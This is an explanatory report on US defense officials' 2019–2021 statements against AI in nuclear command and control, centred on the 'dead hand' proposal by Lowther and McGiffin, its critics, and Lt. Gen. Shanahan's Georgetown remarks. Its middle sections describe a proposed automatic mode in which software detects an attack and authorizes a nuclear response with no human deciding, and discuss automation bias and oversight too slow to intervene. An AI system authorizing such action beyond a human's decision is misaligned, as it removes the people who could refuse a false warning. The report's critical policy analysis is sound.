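# US Defense Officials' Statements Against AI in Nuclear Command, 2019–2021

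## The offices, systems and terms behind the statements

Between 2019 and 2021, several senior US defense officials said publicly that artificial intelligence should stay out of nuclear command and control, or that a human must always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The best-known statement came in September 2019 from Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's new AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). He told an audience at Georgetown University that he wanted AI throughout the department but would pause at nuclear command and control, as Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reported. A month earlier, two deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had proposed what Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up as AI control over the launch button. Shanahan rejected the idea. Leaders of Strategic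 Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for the nuclear forces, also made statements, and in 2021 there was a call for an official declaration. Taken literally, keeping AI out of nuclear command and control would rule out even software that sorts radar data or schedules repairs at a missile base, while requiring a human to make the decision to use a weapon would still allow such software.

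### Command and control, with and without communications

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapon operations, from planning and warning to the order to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities and equipment the president uses to exercise that authority. In his article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written after he left the service, Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. For example, directing a submarine to fire is part of NC2, while the aircraft and radios that carry the order are part of NC3.

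People often confuse NC2 and NC3, and official usage is inconsistent too. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* assigns five functions to NC3, while Shanahan, following Air Force doctrine, assigns the same five to NC2. Specialists can cope with the inconsistency, but it makes a statement ruling AI out of "nuclear command and control" ambiguous, because the official may mean the president's authority or the entire apparatus that serves it.

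Only the president can authorize the use of a nuclear weapon. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the military commanders advise. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for the system, under which forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. A machine that gets an order through after an attack has wrecked the command posts helps meet the "always" requirement, but any new route by which an order could reach the forces must also meet the "never" requirement.

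In an attack, the system would work roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it. Analysts and computers combine those reports with intelligence. Operators check what their displays show by speaking to the sensor sites, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, judges whether North America is under attack. To guard against a false alarm, the department looks for two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared. The president receives the assessment on an emergency conference call. If the president orders a strike, command posts send the forces a coded emergency action message.

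### The five functions and the software in them

The definitions in the table follow Shanahan's article. Most of the entries on software come from Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

| Function | What it covers | Plain example | Where software could enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
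| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces | A base takes a missile out of service for repair | Tracking readiness; predicting which part will fail |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Staff match a weapon to a target | Generating strike options and re-ranking them as intelligence changes |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces and world events | A satellite registers a rocket launch | Merging radar and satellite data; telling warheads from decoys |
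| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about use | The president confers with advisers | Laying out options and their likely consequences |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | A command post sends an authenticated order to a submarine | Composing and routing the order; at the extreme, issuing it with no human involved |

Some of this software is already in use. According to Saltini and colleagues, algorithms in the warning system use sensor data to characterize possible threats, and other programs automatically report the status of the forces. Software in command centers presents options under time pressure, and pre-programmed systems compose the emergency message once a human has decided. Much of NC3 is secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred some of this from open sources, so their list is best read as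 an informed outline.

Automation is not new in nuclear command. Cortino and Murphy recount that in the late 1950s the air defense system SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link early warning to the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. An official who wanted to keep AI out in 2019 was therefore opposing a newer kind of software in a system that had used computers for sixty years. The line between the older and newer kinds is not obvious, and a short public remark seldom makes clear where it falls.

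The launch decision falls under decision-making, and its execution under force direction. But in making that decision, the president relies on what monitoring and planning supply. In his 2025 article, Shanahan describes the choice to use a nuclear weapon as the culmination of a process with many interdependent systems, and warns that an error in one can spread to the rest. If a program misreads a sensor, the mistake may reach the president as a confident assessment, even though a human fully controls the last step.

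### Two hundred systems, due for replacement

On 5 January 2021, Adm. Charles Richard, then the commander of STRATCOM, told reporters at a session of the Defense Writers Group (2021) that NC3 had "over 204 individual systems". Cortino and Murphy give more than 250 components, which may reflect a different way of counting rather than growth. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise without belonging to it.

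Much of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system was old when the statements began. A brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drawing on a May 2019 workshop at STRATCOM, dated the last comprehensive update to the 1980s. In July 2018 the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had made STRATCOM's commander the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise, and in 2019 a multi-billion-dollar modernization was beginning. The Department of Defense lists "advance decision support technology" among the modernization's aims, along with protection against cyber and space threats. Decision support means software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. The aim does not mention AI, but AI is an obvious way to provide such support, so a strict ban across NC3 would have limited how the department could pursue that aim.

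Two of Richard's remarks to the reporters complicate any such ban. He said the next generation of NC3 would arrive in increments, with updates coming much faster than new submarines or bombers. The department could therefore add a little AI with each increment, without ever having to decide at a single point whether to allow it. He also said that nuclear and conventional command and control had "always been intertwined". Software that a service buys for conventional operations can therefore end up informing nuclear ones.

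### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan (not the general of the same surname) ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memorandum of 27 June 2018. The law firm Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018) quotes the center's "overarching goal of accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities" and of spreading and coordinating AI across the department. The center answered to the chief information officer, who runs the Pentagon's information technology. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted the first projects launched within 90 days and that the center would take over Project Maven, which used machine learning to help analysts with intelligence from drones and other sensors.

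Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described the center as having oversight of almost all AI efforts in the services and defense agencies. In his Senate testimony of 12 March 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, General Shanahan (2019) described a narrower role. The JAIC would coordinate AI projects above $15 million a year, but it would not control their funding or how the services carried them out. The center was also small. In JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019), he recalled that it had had a handful of people and no money a year earlier. By the day of that briefing, 30 August 2019, it had just over 60 government employees.

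Its first projects were a long way from nuclear war:

- predicting mechanical failures in the H-60 helicopter
- helping relief crews respond to wildfires and floods
- detecting suspicious activity on the department's networks
- information operations
- automating office work

For fiscal year 2020, Shanahan announced a project more closely related to combat, called "AI for maneuver and fires". It covered target development, faster links from sensors to weapons, and joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to connect all the services' forces.

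The JAIC did not run nuclear systems and, as Breaking Defense noted in its Georgetown report, had no part in the NC3 modernization. Its director could say with authority what his own office would refuse to build, but STRATCOM and the services would decide what went into NC3. But if conventional and nuclear command share systems, as Richard said, work on joint command and control could affect nuclear systems even if no project was labeled nuclear.

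Shanahan, who received his commission in 1984, had come to the job through operations and intelligence. His biography in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point lists posts as deputy director for global operations on the Joint Staff and commander of the 25th Air Force, which had 30,000 people working in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. He then became the first director of Project Maven and, in January 2019, of the JAIC. He retired in 2020 after 36 years in the military, according to the Center for a New American Security's profile *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. His job at the JAIC was to get the armed forces to adopt AI faster, which is a large part of why his exception for nuclear weapons attracted attention.

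### What "AI" meant in 2019

In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns. This definition is broad enough to cover much existing warning software, but the Pentagon was buying narrower systems, nearly all of which used machine learning for one task at a time. The uses that DSIAC's *Pentagon Outlines AI strategy* highlights from the summary include analyzing images, predicting when critical parts will fail and reducing repetitive manual work.

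The helicopter project shows how such a program works. Engineers collect sensor readings and maintenance records from many aircraft, including which parts failed and when. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match those records, then estimates the risk of failure for aircraft that were not in the data. Shanahan told the Senate that the JAIC had started with the H-60 partly because there was enough data to train the algorithms. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that the department was trying AI in lower-consequence work before applying it to riskier operations, and a mechanic can usually catch a wrong forecast about an engine part.

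The launch decision is close to the worst case on both counts. Shanahan pointed out in a 2025 article that states have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice and have seriously considered it in relatively few crises, so there is very little experience to learn from. He was writing about large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which do not appear among the JAIC's 2019 projects, but his point applies to any program that learns from examples. It applies less to situation monitoring. Rocket launches are frequent, so a program that classifies their heat signatures would have far more examples to learn from.

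### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when the system can act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that "on the loop" had become the Pentagon's standard term for AI and weapons, partly because fields such as cyber defense need responses too fast to wait for a person. In the same article, it reported that a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force. The two positions seem hard to reconcile for a weapon that can fire unless someone stops it.

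For nuclear weapons, the difference between having a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens if nobody acts. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes. Suppose a program has detected an attack and prepared a response, but the president cannot be reached or cannot decide what to do. The launch would go ahead with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop.

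Keeping a human in the loop ensures that a person approves a decision, but not that the person considers it carefully. In a 2025 article, Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and expects it to be worse in a crisis, when time is short and information is ambiguous. A president who approves the only option on the screen, based on an assessment he cannot check, is still in the loop. The phrase also doesn't cover the rest of the system, so AI could do most of the monitoring and planning while a human held the launch decision.

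### Four questions to put to each statement

Between 2019 and 2021, the officials spoke in interviews, at conferences and in answer to reporters, and they did not all object to the same thing. Four questions help distinguish their positions.

1. What does the statement exclude? It may be only the launch decision, or it may be any AI in NC3. As an essay from CSIS observes, neither AI nor NC3 is a single thing, so "no AI in NC3" could mean a ban across some two hundred systems or a refusal to automate one order.
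2. Whom does it bind? The JAIC's director could commit his own center, and STRATCOM's commander had a say in the requirements for NC3. Neither could commit a later president, let alone another country, and a remark to an audience carries less weight than a written policy.
3. Does it hold for now or for good? "Not yet" and "never" sound alike while the technology is poor.
4. What reason does the speaker give? He may think the software unreliable or untested, fear that people will defer to it, or believe that a human being has to answer for an act of this kind. The reason often decides how long the objection lasts, since better test results would remove a worry about immature technology and would do nothing to a belief about responsibility.

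## The August 2019 proposal for an automated nuclear response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* on 16 August in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president too little time to answer a nuclear attack, so the United States might need an AI system that could respond on instructions the president had given beforehand. A dead hand is a system meant to launch a nuclear response after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. The name comes from a Soviet system, Perimeter. Shanahan rejected the article in September 2019.

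Adam Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute and taught courses on nuclear command for the Air Force. He had served in the Navy and held several federal nuclear policy posts. Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel with 17 years in the nuclear enterprise, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Both men taught the subject to officers, but neither could order such a system built, and they stated that the views were theirs alone. Press coverage was less careful about this. Tangermann wrote on the website Futurism, in *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, that the pair wanted to give an AI the launch codes. The text also ran on an Air Force site, as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which probably added to the confusion.

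### From faster missiles to weaker deterrence

Lowther and McGiffin divide the work of nuclear command into three steps: detect an attack, decide on a response, and direct the forces to carry it out. All three have to fit between the enemy's launch and the time warheads start destroying the command system. They call the shrinking of this interval "attack-time compression." They describe it as an old process, since Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States and the missiles that followed needed half an hour or less.

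In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin were worried about weapons that are fast, hard to detect, or both. Hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power at five times the speed of sound or more. Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched by rocket and then maneuver as they glide through the atmosphere, so the defender may not learn the target until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they avoid radar by flying low and taking indirect routes. Russia already had stealthy cruise missiles in service, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that it would use them first, against the command posts and communications on which any US response depends.

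The US command system was designed to respond to missiles fired from deep inside Soviet territory. If it is now too slow, or breaks before the president's order gets out, retaliation may fail. "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" argues that deterrence depends on the adversary believing that it cannot prevent retaliation. Deterrence could therefore weaken without an attack if Moscow or Beijing concluded that a surprise strike might work.

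A shorter warning time weakens deterrence only to the extent that US retaliation depends on acting before the first warheads land.

### Thirty, fifteen and six minutes

The article gives about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile, about 15 for a submarine-launched missile, and as little as six for a hypersonic cruise missile. The first two figures are standard, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives nearly the same ones.

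The six-minute figure comes from Richard Moore, an engineer at the think tank RAND. Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017) attributed the same figure to him, for missiles fired from aircraft. It came up in connection with a RAND study of a different problem, which RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) describes as the spread of such missiles to more countries. Six minutes is a plausible flight time for a missile fired from nearby. At Mach 5, the speed Lowther and McGiffin give, a missile covers very roughly 600 kilometers in that time, so a Russian aircraft would have to fire from about that distance from Washington. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledge that adversaries were still developing these missiles.

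Moore was counting six minutes from launch to impact, but later in the article Lowther and McGiffin describe a president with "at most, six minutes to make a decision". If the whole flight takes six minutes, the president has much less time than that to decide, and perhaps none.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, reconstructed the response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. His unofficial timeline can be used to work out how much time a given missile flight time leaves for a response. A satellite detects the missile's plume one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. Staff then reach the president and the advisers, and at minute 9 the commander of STRATCOM begins a briefing that lasts about a minute. The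 president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17, while ground radars confirm the attack. The Pentagon sends the order by minute 20, crews authenticate it by minute 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to detonate between minutes 27 and 30.

| Flight time in the article | Where Blair's sequence stands at impact |
| --- | --- |
| About 30 minutes (land-based missile) | The president has had about seven minutes to deliberate, and the silo missiles have just gone |
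| About 15 minutes (submarine-launched missile) | Radars have only just confirmed the attack, and the president is still deliberating |
| As little as 6 minutes (hypersonic cruise missile) | Staff are still trying to reach the president |

People would surely hurry or skip steps in a shorter attack, so the figures in the lower rows are rough. Estimates for the 30-minute case also differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts give the president less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. All of these estimates support Lowther and McGiffin's basic complaint that a president who wants to fire before the warheads land has very little time to think.

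Blair's figures suggest that automating only the president's part would still be too slow. Even if no time passed between the first assessment at minute 4 and the president's order at about minute 17 and a half, assessing the attack and sending and authenticating the order would take about eight and a half minutes, too long to beat a missile that arrives in six. The machine would also have to do some of the warning teams' or launch crews' work. And it would have to act before the radars had confirmed what the satellite saw, without the usual check against a false alarm.

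Not all of the new weapons shorten warning, however. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated the flight of a glider based on an experimental US vehicle, the HTV-2. Air resistance slows a glider throughout its flight, and one that starts gliding at 6 kilometers per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometers. Over intercontinental distances, it arrives later than a comparable ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. It also gets so hot that existing infrared satellites could detect it for most of the flight. Tracy and Wright modeled a US test vehicle, not Russia's Avangard, but air resistance and heating affect any glider.

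Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Faster software would not help in that case, because a decision cannot begin until something has detected the attack. Better sensors might help, and so might command posts that survive the strike.

The 15-minute submarine missile is the best case for Lowther and McGiffin's argument, but by 2019 US planners had faced that threat for half a century. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, describes firing on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019).

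### Three options without AI, and a fourth with it

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies before AI. The first is a stronger second strike, with forces and command posts that can survive a surprise attack and still answer it. Land-based missiles, for example, would move by road and rail instead of sitting in silos. A president would then not need to decide in minutes. They object that this accepts many American deaths in the first strike, and possibly the loss of the leadership. It would also radically change a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

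The second option is preemption, in which the United States would invest in intelligence to detect a coming attack and would strike first. "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" calls this antithetical to American values, though perhaps preferable to the destruction of American society. Preemption also moves the risk of error earlier, because the president would act on a forecast of a launch rather than an actual one.

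The third option is to put the adversary under the same time pressure by placing nuclear cruise missiles or intermediate-range missiles near its borders and coasts, in the hope that both sides would find the situation intolerable and negotiate. "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" says the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces came about this way. It acknowledges that the approach fails if one power, such as China, refuses to take part, and that fear of surprise attack can be destabilizing.

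The fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. For example, a president might approve a small reply to a strike on one base and a much larger one to a strike on the missile fields. The system would then have to detect an attack, confirm that it was real, work out which kind it was, and direct the forces to carry out the matching response.

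The proposal divides the launch decision between a human, who writes the rule in peacetime, and a machine, which determines in a crisis whether the rule applies. The president approves a type of response but not the particular launch, so no human is in the loop. A person might still be on the loop, supervising the system and able to intervene, but that oversight would mean very little in a six-minute attack.

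Lowther and McGiffin do not keep to this strong version throughout. As a model, they cite Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and suggest that software might combine the events of an attack and their timing into a quick understanding of the situation. But they acknowledge that while a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, nobody can practice nuclear war that way. They end up proposing decision support, which is far milder than the proposal in the title. They conclude that AI is perhaps best placed to *assist* humans in detecting an attack and picking the planned option that fits, and that it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree".

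### How the idea differed from Perimeter

The title suggests a comparison with the Soviet system Perimeter that fits only in part. According to Field, Perimeter had to detect both the loss of the military hierarchy and signs of a nuclear explosion. Three officers in a deep bunker would then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off the remaining missiles. Other accounts make the system sound more automatic. Lowther and McGiffin quote the journalist David Hoffman's phrase "ultrafast and automated" to describe what happened after the leadership had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's rocket forces, who said Perimeter had been improved and still functioned.

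Their own system would, in their words, go far beyond a dead man's switch, because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming attack. Field inferred that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation before launching. Perimeter's second condition required a nuclear explosion on the ground, which guarded against accidental launches caused by false missile warnings from faulty satellites. The American system would have been exposed to that kind of error.

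Another difference is that a Soviet leader who believed Perimeter would avenge him could wait to see whether a warning was real, while an American president who had switched on the proposed system would have given up the chance to wait.

### How firmly they proposed it

The wording is cautious nearly everywhere except in the title. They write that the United States "may need" such a system and that "it may be necessary" to develop one. They also write that AI is no panacea, its failures are numerous, and nobody should dismiss respected experts' worry that designers cannot control what they create. They want someone to take shrinking decision time seriously, and they say in the conclusion that their primary concern is not whether the country builds the AI system, takes one of the other options or finds another path.

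Field still thought they clearly favored AI, which is a fair reading because they put it last, after listing the drawbacks of three other options, and said it could overcome the time problem. But they never recommended that the department start building it, and criticism of the title alone leaves about half the article unaddressed.

### The replies of August and September 2019

Field's article came out on 30 August in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers. His main example was a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet warning system registered five incoming missiles. The duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the signal to be an error and reported it as one. Field doubted that an AI would have reached the same conclusion. The United States also had several false warnings during the Cold War, according to the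 Congressional Research Service.

According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of a fast-launch option argue that in such cases the president can always delay and wait for better information, and that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This argument assumes that a human can hesitate, as in the existing system. It doesn't apply to an automatic system, so the Petrov case counts more heavily against the strong version of the proposal than against ordinary launch on warning.

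Field used a study of pilots to illustrate a problem with the weaker version, in which AI only assists. The pilots told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in simulations they trusted it anyway and afterwards reported corroborating evidence that had never existed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that this kind of automation bias might keep a future officer in Petrov's position from using his judgment, or that there might be no one in that position at all.

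Horowitz also objected that a warning algorithm would have to be trained on simulated data because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. This slightly overstates the problem, since there is also data from many real rocket launches. But those launches don't show what the start of a nuclear war looks like, which the proposed system would have to recognize to choose a response.

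His last point addressed the assumption about timing, arguing that if enough forces survive a first strike, the United States can absorb some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate. Blair's timeline supports him on the survival of the weapons, since US submarines would begin firing only at about minute 35, after the first Russian warheads had landed. Field reports Lowther and McGiffin's reply that a second strike means there has already been a first one. Their own article contains a better reply, that a surviving submarine still needs an order and the attack may have destroyed the means of sending it. The disagreement is then about whether the communications would survive, and sturdier communications would address that without any machine making a decision.

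Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction and an Army reservist, gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), published in War on the Rocks on 11 September. He wanted AI as a decision aid, and thought software that immediately connected related pieces of intelligence would be invaluable. His example was the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that US intelligence photographed in 1962 at a naval base known for storing warheads, and again as it unloaded in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

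O'Brien rejected the claim that the new weapons had changed the strategic balance. He wrote that Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight and so gives leaders more time, even if they cannot tell where it will land. Tracy and Wright's modeling later supported him on speed. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could threaten ports but hardly STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but they had been able to do so for decades. O'Brien did not discuss the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, the source of the most alarming number in the original article. This omission somewhat weakens his emphatic "no", though that missile was also the least mature of the threats.

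His second argument would hold even if the threats were new. An adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to US sensors before a crisis, and it will attack the sensors and networks once fighting starts. Unlike a Go program, which always has the position of every stone, a nuclear command system might lack the data to distinguish a failed radar from a bombed one. O'Brien asked how software designed to tolerate missing data would do better than the people it replaced. The objection is strongest for a surprise attack on the command system, the situation the proposal was meant to address.

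He also held that a computer must never make such a decision because it cannot be accountable. Better software would not resolve that objection. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president remains accountable for approving the responses, but the president would not be the one who determined that the attack was real.

O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to address the time problem, including mobile command posts, backup communications and mid-air refueling for the next Air Force One. O'Brien also suggested a letter of last resort, which gives a submarine commander a leader's sealed instructions for use if the government is gone. As in the fourth option, the leader decides in advance, but a human officer opens the letter after the catastrophe and has time to make sure that it has happened.

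### What the authors answered

Lowther, by then teaching at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, replied to the critics on 4 October 2019 in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He admitted that the original article's title had been deliberately provocative and complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He repeated that AI had been one of four options, and he now wrote of an "artificial intelligence-informed" command system, which sounds closer to decision support. Yet he still expected that time pressure might turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct", with the president choosing a response before the attack.

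He answered the objection that AI makes mistakes by saying that humans make them too, under stress and in groups. He said nuclear safety has always come from layers of protection rather than perfect individuals, and that safety with AI would have to come from layers as well. This is a reasonable standard, but the proposal would remove one of the layers, the person who can refuse to believe the warning. He added that the limits of AI in 2019 might not last one, five or ten years, so he saw the technical objections as temporary.

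Both men renewed the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks on 28 March 2024, and this time they described a mechanism. After an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, which a president might switch on during a crisis and announce to the adversary, the system would select the matching response and authorize it without the president. They opposed any use of general AI. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before an assessment moved forward, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

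The 2024 version answers the complaint that the first one was vague, and many critics of the original could discuss its manual mode. The automatic mode still has the old problems. Algorithms of different designs may catch each other's mistakes, but they can all be wrong if they receive the same false signal from one satellite. If they disagree, a human has to step in, and that takes the minutes the system was supposed to save. Lowther and McGiffin write that their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority, which is hard to reconcile with a mode in which the software determines that an attack is under way and authorizes the response.

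## Shanahan at Georgetown University, September 2019

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan answered the dead-hand article on 25 September 2019, forty days after it came out. He spoke at Georgetown University's annual Kalaris Intelligence Conference, whose theme that year was AI and national security. Jason Matheny interviewed him on stage. Matheny directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at the university that helped organize the conference. He had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

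Most of the interview seems to have been about running the JAIC. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019), Shanahan described the center's origins and first projects, and said that finding, cleaning and labeling data was 80 percent of the challenge. That day's administrative news was that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, had agreed to help the JAIC with contracting and its shared software platform. In the trade press, Nextgov's *GSA Teams With Pentagon AI Shop for Centers of Excellence Program* (2019) and Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) both led with the agreement and did not mention nuclear weapons.

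### The only report of the nuclear remarks

At least five publications covered the interview, but of these only Breaking Defense reported what Shanahan said about nuclear command. Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. wrote the article, which SDQuébec reposted under his name. The event's web page, CSET's *2019 Kalaris Conference* (2019), links to a recording of the livestream but does not include a transcript. Anyone who quotes the remarks without watching the recording is relying on what Freedberg chose to report.

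Freedberg does not report whether Matheny asked about nuclear weapons or Shanahan brought them up, and the quotations support either reading. Shanahan called himself the strongest proponent of AI in the department and then added that there was "one area where I pause", which sounds like an exception he volunteered. But his comment on the dead-hand article, "I read that", sounds like a reply to someone who had mentioned it. He may have named the exception himself before Matheny followed up. This slightly affects how much weight to give his words, because someone who volunteers an exception has probably thought about it beforehand, while his dismissal of the article, which he called "my immediate answer", may have been unprepared.

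Several of the quotations also contain ellipses, which can mark either words the reporter left out or a break in the speaker's own sentence. In the most important passage of Freedberg's text, one ellipsis separates "the ultimate human decision that needs to be made" from "nuclear command and control", and another comes just before "the immaturity of technology today". Any words omitted there might have shown whether Shanahan meant only the launch decision or the whole command system, and which technology he thought immature.

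Two reporters' versions of a sentence about Russia and China give some idea of how much such cuts can matter. In The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown Research Centers Host AI Conference* (2019), Shanahan says that his side works openly and talks about ethics, and that he does not see "that same approach from Russia and China". In Breaking Defense he says almost the same sentence, but then explains that the United States differs by testing rigorously before it fields anything that could put lives at stake. He may have made the remark twice, but more likely he made it once, in a longer answer that covered both subjects, and each reporter kept a different part. The ethics version is close to what he had told reporters on 30 August, in an opening statement that the JAIC published. There is no second report of the nuclear remarks to compare.

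### Shanahan's words and the reporter's

Freedberg quoted four remarks about nuclear command and added his own descriptions. The table lists each remark and description separately, with what it would rule out on its own.

| Wording | Whose it is | What it would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "one area where I pause" | Shanahan | AI in nuclear command and control, for the moment |
| "No. We do not." | Shanahan, on the dead-hand article | An automated nuclear response |
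| "the ultimate human decision" | Shanahan, next to an ellipsis | Giving the launch decision to software |
| "the immaturity of technology today" | Shanahan, next to an ellipsis | Using AI before the military has tested it |
| The last thing he would integrate AI with | Freedberg's paraphrase | AI in launch controls, probably for good |
| The JAIC "won't automate nuclear response" | Subheading | An automated response built by one office |
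| "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control" | Headline | All AI in nuclear command and control |

Freedberg's paraphrase is stronger than Shanahan's remark. After observing that generals in films hand AI the nuclear launch controls first, Freedberg wrote that for Shanahan they would come last. "The last thing I would do" ordinarily means something I would never do, though taken literally it would only put nuclear weapons at the end of the list. The headline, which is what people remember, is stronger still, since "no AI" leaves no room for hesitation or a later date. The subheading is much closer to the quotations.

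Freedberg also noted that the JAIC had no role in the NC3 modernization. That undercuts the headline, because the JAIC could not keep AI out of a system it had no part in.

### A flat refusal and a pause

"No. We do not." is the clearest of the four remarks. Shanahan was responding to the title of the article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, so he was rejecting a system that would respond to an attack without a human deciding at the time. Freedberg explained the title only by referring to the Soviet system, but in rejecting that, Shanahan surely rejected the more ambitious American version too.

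The remarks Freedberg quoted do not address the milder suggestion at the end of Lowther and McGiffin's article, that AI might help people detect an attack and find the plan that fits it, or the shrinking warning time behind that suggestion. O'Brien, whose rejection two weeks earlier was just as firm, had addressed both. A stage interview is a poor place for that kind of detail, and nuclear command was not Shanahan's job, but Lowther and McGiffin could fairly have said that he had responded only to their title.

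For uses of AI short of an automated response, the evidence of Shanahan's position is the word "pause", which expresses hesitation rather than refusal. He paused over all of NC2, but "the ultimate human decision", if it means anything definite, means the decision to launch. Nobody would use that phrase for a decision such as when to overhaul a missile.

The most natural reading is that Shanahan ruled out an automated launch and reserved judgment on other uses of AI in nuclear command and control. A stricter reading, that he wanted no AI in nuclear command and control, is also reasonable. He named the whole area as his one exception, urged great care, and gave no example of a nuclear use he would accept. But he did not promise that the exception would be permanent.

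Shanahan expressed the exception for nuclear command as his own view ("I pause", "my immediate answer") and cited no directive or policy. He could not commit STRATCOM, the services or his own successor to it. The Pentagon merged the JAIC, the organization he spoke for, into a new office in February 2022, less than two and a half years after the interview.

### What more testing could settle

Shanahan limited his remark about immaturity to "today" and then said he wanted "a lot of time to test and evaluate", so his objection could cease to apply as the technology matures. Elsewhere in the interview, he said the JAIC would start with a narrow use of AI, such as software that helps a small drone clear a cave, and prove that it worked before producing it on a large scale. The military would learn what the software could and could not do through experiments, modeling and simulation, and wargames.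 He said the armed forces had treated every earlier technology this way and that he expected AI to be no different.

In nuclear command, that method would probably start with tasks far from the launch decision, perhaps missile maintenance. Shanahan did not propose this, but nothing he said rules it out.

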